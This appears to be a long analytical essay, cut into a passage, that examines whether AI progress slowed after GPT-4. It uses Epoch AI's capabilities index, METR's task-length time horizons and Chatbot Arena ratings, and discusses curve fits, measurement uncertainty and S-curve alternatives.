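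Later data have roughly halved the width of GPT-4's 90 percent interval. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 is at 126.2, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1. It is now less likely that GPT-4 was underestimated by enough for the 2023 gain to match the 2024 gain. GPT-3.5's score is still uncertain, and the two gains would be equal if its true score was about 110, which is inside its interval.

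The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also depends on which version of GPT-3.5 is used. The September 2026 data leave out models released before 2023, but include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The June 2023 version scores 113.0, the November 2023 version 118.2 and the January 2024 version 114.3. GPT-4 scores 13.2 points above the lowest of these, which is nearly twice the 7.2-point gain in the table but still less than the 16.5-point gain from GPT-4 to o1.

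Reasoning models account for much of the gain in 2024, but models without that training improved as well. In the September 2026 data, the best non-reasoning model went from 126.2 at the end of 2023 to 135.2 in December 2024, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. That is a gain of 9.0, slightly more than the whole frontier gained in 2023, though the difference is well within the uncertainty. The rise came in small steps:

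| Non-reasoning model | Release in 2024 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, new version | April | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June | 130.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, new version | September | 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October | 134.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December | 135.2 |

None of these releases scored more than 3 points higher than the one before it, which fits the impression of people who judged each release separately and saw no large improvement. Their combined gain was larger than the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the December 2025 scores.

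Still, people had good reason to keep thinking that progress had slowed since GPT-4. According to the index, that was correct in August 2024 but out of date within weeks. By early September, the frontier had gained only 3.8 points in the year and a half since GPT-4, or about 2.5 a year. It gained another 12.7 points by the end of December, nearly all from o1-mini and o1.

### Dating the acceleration

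Epoch AI has searched the index for a change of pace three times, with a different method each time. For the first search, in December 2025, Epoch AI took 149 models and kept only those that set a new record on release. This left 17 points. It then fitted a line with a single bend:

ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the date of the bend. The pace is b before the bend and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. At that date the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year, a factor of 1.85.

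A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so it has to fit better by enough to justify its two extra parameters. The bent line scored better on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, the AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and the BIC (47.0 against 50.4), where lower is better. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. This is decent evidence, but it would not convince someone with strong reasons to expect steady progress. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the 17 points, and the bent line scored better about 90 percent of the time on the AIC and 80 percent on the BIC.

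The 90 percent intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace, 13 to 18 for the later pace, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one. The date of the acceleration is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in 2024 in the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the research organisation METR.

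I would not read much into the date of 8 April. (The fitted line has to be continuous, so it cannot jump.)

When scores jump, as they did with o1-mini and o1, the best-fitting line starts to bend some months early to reach the higher scores. One of the 17 points may also have the wrong date. The December 2025 data list a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, at 132.3. The September 2026 data list the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7, so the earlier analysis probably dated the September improvement to May. Both effects would make the estimated bend earlier.

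In the second search, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight candidate trends fit four measures of progress. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task length, a mathematics index built from several tests, and an index built from WeirdML. The candidates were a straight line, a line with an optional bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen smoothly.

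Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, to avoid rewarding those that merely followed past data closely. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date (June 2024 at the earliest for the ECI), measured the error in its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also ran the comparison on several versions of the data, including one that drew a straight line between successive records, so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

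Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning trend and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it accelerated in one particular way.

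WeirdML was the exception and showed no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also points out that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The result is a counterexample to the idea that everything sped up in 2024, but a straight line does not support the claim that progress slowed.

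For the third search, in September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the two separate lines to newer data. Non-reasoning records rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Reasoning records rose by 14 points a year from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

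The three analyses give different figures mainly because they cover different periods and treat the jump to reasoning models differently. The first analysis puts the earlier pace at 8.3 points a year because it includes 2022 and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The third puts it at 6 because it starts at GPT-4, so it omits that step and begins with the flat year. The later pace is 15.5 points a year with the bent line, which includes the jump in its slope, and 14 with the separate lines, which treat the jump as a one-time step.

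The choice of starting point is the more important difference for the slowdown claim. An analysis that begins with GPT-4 can show that progress later sped up, but not whether it returned to the pace of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The December 2025 and April 2026 analyses both go back to GPT-3.5 and include that step, but their measurements of it depend on the uncertain early scores.

The non-reasoning models, which gained 6 points a year overall, also sped up. They gained 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and 11.1 in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, not far below the pace of the reasoning models. Some of the acceleration therefore seems to have begun before o1, or at least independently of it, even if the April date is unreliable.

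Since then the index has risen at a fairly even pace, with pauses. The best score rose 12.4 points during 2025, from 142.7 to 155.1. It rose 16.5 points in 2024, but that year included the jump to reasoning models. In the September data, no model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 during the summer of 2026, and by late August the record was about 2.5 points below the trend line.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* initially reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI later revised to 169. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That score was at the top of the 90 percent interval of 164 to 174 implied by the September trend line, which had a central estimate of about 168 for that date. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Claude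 Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

With seven weeks of 2026 left, the year's gain was already about 19 points, the largest in the data. The switch to the Bayesian method makes this figure slightly uncertain, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. They also caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. This is a fair reason not to announce another acceleration, but it casts less doubt on the more modest conclusion that yearly gains have not kept shrinking.

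### How far to trust the scale

There are only seventeen records, and their uneven spread over time is a bigger problem than their small number. Only six came before April 2024, and three of those, from December 2021 and January 2022, have intervals at least 27 points wide. The earlier pace of 8.3 points a year therefore depends heavily on a few research systems for which there is little data.

However, these old systems make the acceleration look smaller. The frontier gained only about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, and the steep climb to GPT-3.5 raises the average to 8.3. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. It did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth in that analysis, but that comparison was made later, in the contest of April 2026.

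The acceleration may also be confined to a few subjects. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Models might have improved more slowly at writing, advice or management without much effect on the index.

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and for software engineering, but scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They therefore cannot show whether models have improved faster in one subject than in another over several years. They can show where a particular model is relatively strong. For example, when Lee first reported GPT-6 Astra's general score of 166, the model had 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.

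Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than two subjects. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at the others. The large improvement from GPT-4 to o1 also appears on GPQA's science questions. Neither finding is much evidence about work that has no answer key, and correlated rankings do not show that the gains are similar in size.

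Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, or publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges the first problem and describes a partial remedy for the second. Epoch runs many of the tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. If training for benchmarks became more common after 2023, it would exaggerate the later gains, but the index can't show by how much.

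The unit of the index is arbitrary, but changing it would not affect the ratio between the gains of 2023 and 2024. If Epoch AI had put GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150, every gain would double. Comparing the two years does require a point to mean the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Epoch AI considers the scale linear in theory, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This assumes that every test obeys the same S-shaped formula, apart from its difficulty and slope. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and put the models in the same order with different distances between them.

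The distances between models on such a scale can change a lot even when the ranking barely does. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale from benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of AI falls once quality is taken into account. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly affected the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, when the main estimate was 0.73.

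Given this objection, the pause after GPT-4 and the recovery that followed are much safer conclusions than the exact ratio between calendar years. For 2023 to match 2024, a point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have to represent 2.3 times as much progress as a point between GPT-4 and o1, which a different curve might conceivably produce. But gains were 0.8 points in the year after GPT-4 and 15.7 points in the following year. For those two years to match, a point just above GPT-4 would have to represent about twenty times as much progress as the average point after it.

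The newest version of the index also has a weakness at the ends of the scale. The formula never reaches exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9 percent before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on how this replacement is made. Using 99 percent instead would lower the log-odds from 6.9 to 4.6, a difference of 23 ECI points on a test with a slope of 0.1. A model's other scores limit the effect, which should matter mostly for the strong models of 2026, since they get perfect scores more often than those of 2023 did. The exact score of Fable 5.2 should therefore be read with caution, but the comparison of 2023 with 2024 above uses scores from before this version.

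A more fundamental objection is that the acceleration of 2024 may come from the tests. One critic has pointed out that reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which such models are good at. Adding those benchmarks could have skewed the scale towards the new models' strengths. Scores on the new tests also tend to rise faster than scores on the old ones for the same gain in ability. If the formula does not fully correct for that, steady progress will appear to speed up as models move from the old tests to the new.

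The same could be true of METR's measure, which also joins easier tests to harder ones. If so, the two measures would agree because they share a distortion, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation. WeirdML is a single, shallow test with no such join, and it shows no acceleration, which also fits this explanation.

To produce the whole measured acceleration of 1.85 times through errors in the slopes alone, the fit would have to underestimate the slopes of the newer tests by nearly half relative to the older ones. For example, suppose two models are really 10 points apart and take a new test with a true slope of 0.2, so that they differ by 2 in log-odds. If the fit gives the test a slope of 0.15, it will place them 13.3 points apart, a third too far. An error of nearly half seems large, given that many models took both kinds of test. A change in the mix of skills is harder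 to rule out, because a single number for capability cannot represent it.

Tests that predate reasoning models are the best check, because new benchmarks cannot explain jumps in their scores. The best GPQA score rose more than twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, and o1-preview did far better than earlier models on the Connections puzzles that Marcus himself had chosen. But both tests reward careful reasoning, so models may have improved unusually fast in that one respect and at the old pace in others.

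Even if the objection were entirely correct, progress would have been steady instead of accelerating. Yearly gains could have shrunk after 2023 only if the distortion were larger than the measured acceleration, and no one has shown that it is close to that large.

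## The length of the tasks that models complete

METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by the time a skilled person needs to do a task. This unit is more familiar than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have no meaning outside the index. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

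### From human working time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, called SWAA, take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one of them, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a script that does it. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. A computer can score all 170 tasks.

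METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded over 800 attempts at the tasks. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

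Each model then attempts each task about eight times, with tools for running commands, and either passes or fails. For every model, METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50 percent), and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 minutes and β is 0.86, the model should complete 80 percent of 8-minute tasks and 20 percent of 200-minute tasks.

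This is almost the formula behind Epoch AI's index, except that it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' scores. Doubling h adds 0.69β to the log-odds of success on every task, so the number of doublings also measures the gain in log-odds, as long as β stays about the same.

A model's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average over tasks that it mostly either can or can't do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

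### The years in doublings

METR has published two versions of its results. The second, *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, dropped 15 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Wikipedia's *METR* lists the horizons from both versions, and *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page, gives many of the first-version figures more precisely. The table shows horizons in minutes for the best models METR measured at the end of each year, and for the original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

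| Model | Release | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.6 | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | not measured | 394 |

In the first version, the longest horizon grew 14-fold in 2023 (from 0.6 to 8.5 minutes) and 4.8-fold in 2024. In the revised version, it grew about 6-fold in 2023 and 10.6-fold in 2024, assuming GPT-3.5's horizon is unchanged from the first version.

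| Gain during the year, in doublings | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.8 | 2.6, with the old GPT-3.5 figure |
| 2024 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

In the first version, task length grew by 1.5 more doublings in 2023 than in 2024, but in the revision it grew by 0.8 more in 2024. The order reversed because METR lowered the GPT-4 Turbo figure, which is both the end point for 2023 and the starting point for 2024. Lowering it by 1.2 doublings reduced the 2023 gain and increased the 2024 gain by that amount.

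Most of the reduction came from the new tasks and from chance, but METR also changed the software that runs the models. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes with the old software and 5 minutes with the new. The software change may also have slightly shortened GPT-4 Turbo's horizon.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. These included o1, whose horizon hardly changed, but not GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to the tools. The revised gain for 2023 therefore compares a model measured on the new tasks with one measured on the old tasks. The gains for 2023 and 2024 would be equal if GPT-3.5's revised horizon were about 20 seconds (3.6 squared, divided by 38, is 0.34 minutes), which is 44 percent below its original estimate. A cut of that size is quite possible, since the revision cut GPT-4's horizon by 35 percent and GPT-4 Turbo's by 57 percent.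 The revision alone therefore can't establish that the gain was larger in 2024.

The old figure for GPT-3.5 is also unreliable. OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later one that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. Its horizon of 36 seconds falls between the SWAA tasks, which end at 30 seconds, and the HCAST tasks, which start at a minute. Success rates jump at that point. METR's Thomas Kwa has argued that errors in such early figures hardly matter for the long-run trend. That seems right for a trend over six years, but a single year's gain depends on two figures, so an error in either matters more.

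Kwa puts the usual error at a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model was obviously better. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because a task suite that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. Even so, a difference of 0.8 doublings between two years would not mean much.

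The later gains are a better test of the claim that progress kept slowing. In both versions, the horizon doubled at least as many times in 2025 as in 2024. The first version is weak evidence for this comparison because its 2025 gain depends on Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95 percent interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The revised gain is more reliable, though METR has since corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to a fifth. Applying the full correction to GPT-5.2 alone would lower the 2025 gain to about 3.1 doublings, slightly below the 2024 gain. It would still be above the 2023 gain unless the correction also lowered GPT-3.5's horizon substantially.

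### The flat year after GPT-4

When years are counted from mid-March, the time horizons show the same pause as Epoch AI's index, followed by a much faster year. In the revised version, the best horizon rose by about 2.5 doublings in the year to GPT-4's release (again using the old GPT-3.5 figure), by less than half a doubling in the next year, and by about four in the year after that. In the first version, the figures are 3.2, 0.7 and 2.7.

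The pause is even clearer at a higher rate of success. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model should complete four times out of five. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a blog post about the revision, thought that this chart looked a lot like stagnation after GPT-4, followed by rapid improvement from reinforcement learning. The revised figures bear this out:

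| Model | Release | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 34 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-4 Turbo, new version | April 2024 | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 57 seconds |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 3 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6 minutes |

The length of the tasks that models could complete did not grow for thirteen months. Gary Marcus was writing about this period when he said that returns were diminishing, and by this measure his description was accurate. The length then grew about tenfold in eight months.

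The same commenter saw progress return to its earlier, slower rate after o3. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 80 percent horizon rose from 24 to 70 minutes, doubling about every six and a half months. The 50 percent horizon took less than four months to double. If the 80 percent horizon is the better guide, the speedup from reasoning models was already fading in 2025, at least for reliable work.

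METR's 80 percent figures are weaker evidence than its 50 percent figures. Both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so the 80 percent point is not a separate measurement, and an improvement on hard tasks can lower it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result, its 50 percent horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 and its 80 percent horizon would have nearly doubled. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve too shallow, which widens the gap between the two horizons.

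This mainly affects the newest models, so it casts more doubt on the slower slope after o3 than on the pause after GPT-4. The figures for the pause, 29 to 57 seconds, are uncertain for a different reason. They fall almost entirely in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, where their exact values depend on the shape of the curve. I am more confident that there was no large gain than that nothing changed.

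METR summarizes the pace by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling time:

| Period | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised doubling time since 2019 still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, which includes results up to April 2026, reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023, so adding newer models has not lengthened either one.

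As with Epoch AI's index, a line that starts at GPT-4 leaves out the jump from GPT-3.5, and the line since 2024 also includes the whole rebound from the flat year. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled every 115 days in the first version and every 144 days with the revised GPT-4 figure. Progress since 2024 was therefore at least as fast as during that jump, which people remember as exceptional, and continued for longer.

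The kinds of failure also changed. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 Turbo and 32 by o1. GPT-4 Turbo kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4 Turbo. Because o1 passed more tasks, the ones it failed were harder.

### Whether a doubling always means the same

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes represents the same amount of progress as a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated the relationship between difficulty and human time from the data rather than assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

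Difficulty for models rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. In that range, a small improvement can greatly increase a model's horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success. A model with a 2-minute horizon needs to get only slightly better to reach a 30-minute one.

Models crossed this range, from 2 to 30 minutes, in 2023 and 2024. In the revised version, it contains about 3.1 of the 3.4 doublings in task length in 2024, but less than one of the 2.6 doublings in 2023. If this is taken literally, the move from 4-minute tasks to 38-minute tasks was much easier than it sounds, and METR's figures would seem to overstate progress in 2024.

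Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results largely removes this worry. Their preferred model also estimates a general ability for each AI, as item response theory does for students. When they rescaled these abilities to fit on METR's chart, the abilities nearly coincided with METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. They matched METR's horizons more closely than the model's own horizons did.

This is because METR fits one straight-line relationship across tasks that take from seconds to many hours, so the flat stretch has only a limited influence on any model's result. In practice, the logarithm of the horizon METR reports is very close to an ability score. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are therefore unreliable as lengths of time, and they are not evidence that o1 could handle tasks ten times as long as GPT-4 could. The number of doublings between models is still a reasonable measure of how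 far apart they are in ability, and the comparison of years above still holds.

Nguyen and Fithian's work also helps test whether METR's acceleration comes from the way it joins easy tasks to hard ones. They estimated each task's difficulty partly from which models passed it, and the resulting model abilities still follow METR's curve. The acceleration therefore can't come from the assumed link between a task's length and its difficulty, though it could still come from a change in the mix of skills between short and long tasks.

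However, minutes seemed to have a meaning of their own, which an ability score lacks. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If METR's chart is really a chart of ability, it is open to the same objection as Epoch AI's index, and the agreement between the two is somewhat less impressive.

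### Other kinds of work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. When METR gave some of its own repair jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well on these jobs as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore best read as two hours of work for a newcomer.

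Time horizons also depend heavily on the subject. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success, which Kwa says he still cannot explain.

Whether progress slowed depends more on the trend in task length than on its level, and the evidence about the trend is better. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no plateau on the messier one. METR later found similar exponential growth in task length in other subjects.

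METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, where time horizons doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's own tasks, the horizons of 2024 models doubled every 143 days. The 70-day figure is probably too short, because SWE-bench raters seem to have underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which makes the weaker, earlier models look worse than they were. Even so, neither set of tasks shows progress slowing during 2024.

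### An S-curve with its turning point in 2025

Exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve look much alike, so steady doubling doesn't rule out an approaching limit. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a plateau about as well. They took the first-version horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted

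horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth in minutes is fastest at the turning point, which they put at 6 June 2025, and slows from then on.

The curve fits closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the last few models. A 10 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while a 100 percent error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds 29. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the task lengths, which gives both models equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. The curve also provides almost no evidence about 2022 to 2024, since errors on the models of those years hardly affect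 the fit.

Later measurements can test their curve. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the turning point, which here falls around June 2025. METR's first-version horizons near that date were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling must be somewhere near 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last model in their data, and METR's first-version estimate for it was already 4 hours and 49 minutes. In the revised version, GPT-5.2 reached about six and a half hours in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The revised tasks give somewhat higher horizons for 2025, which might raise the implied ceiling to about five hours, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that. METR's lowest alternative estimate for that model, which drops all publicly available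 tasks and corrects for errors in the human times, is a little over five hours. A turning point in June 2025 is therefore very hard to defend.

The same authors also propose a more interesting model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the two multiply, one can keep the total growing nearly exponentially while the other levels off. On this account, progress appeared steady because a new technique arrived just as the gains from an old one were running out, and growth would end unless another breakthrough followed.

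The estimated turning points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A turning point is where growth in minutes is fastest, so in this model base ability was still rising quickly at the end of 2024, even if it was doubling more slowly than before. The first date therefore supports the critics of 2024 less than it might seem to. It is also uncertain, because nearly every later AI model in the data combines the two components and the fit separates them by assumption.

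METR's measurements can't yet test the second date, because the two-component model and METR's exponential trend give similar forecasts until about July 2026, and METR's latest horizon is from May. Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November 2026, shows no sign that reasoning models had levelled off by then. But the index uses a different scale, and a few months is a short period for a test.

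In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four curves to the revised data: steady exponential growth, two curves that allow the pace to change, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The exponential curve reaches month-long tasks around September 2028, while the levelling curve almost never reaches them.

METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and because tiny differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but less of a reason to think there is none. Moss also found that adding the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet creates a visible kink, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. The kink is an acceleration in 2024, which counts against a slowdown that began in 2023 and continued.

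### The shortage of long tasks

The 2026 figures that are the strongest evidence against the S-curve are also METR's least certain. The revised suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. None takes longer than 30 hours. Data were already sparse in 2025, when only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range that the best models had reached, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December of that year.

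With so few tasks, a handful can change the result. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and without those tasks Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference comes from the RE-Bench problems, on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them.

The human times are rough as well. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest are probably there because METR overestimated their length. A tentative correction for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, but makes little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that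 a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the measured acceleration of 2025. Such an error could have little effect on the comparison of 2023 with 2024, because horizons were still measured in minutes then.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from early 2026, extrapolated the 2019 to 2025 trend to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer tasks. METR lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models that do not yet have a horizon estimate.

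## Votes on answers and experiments with people at work

A computer can mark METR's tasks and most of the tests in Epoch AI's index, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Users might have found that each year's models added less even while test scores kept rising. The largest record of their opinions comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website, now called Arena, that began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. Arena (2026) puts the total at 9.2 million by 22 November 2026.

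### How votes become ratings

Each model has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with the same rating should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points to 91 percent. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a rating gap is a difference in log-odds.

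The formula comes from chess, where the Elo system adjusts players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. The Arena used Elo at first, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site. In December 2023 the Arena switched to the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the ratings that make the full set of votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The method assumes that competitors never improve, which is wrong for chess players but reasonable for a fixed version of an AI model.

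Because the site keeps re-estimating its ratings, a comparison across years should use ratings from a single date. Two later snapshots contain most of the models needed. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026) is an automated copy of the leaderboard for all requests. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) is the site's own page, but this snapshot covers only hard requests.

| Model | All requests, February 2026 | Hard requests, October 2025 |
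|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version | 1224 | 1222 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1287 | 1299 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 1313 | 1308 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1322 | 1324 |
| o1 | 1402 | 1413 |

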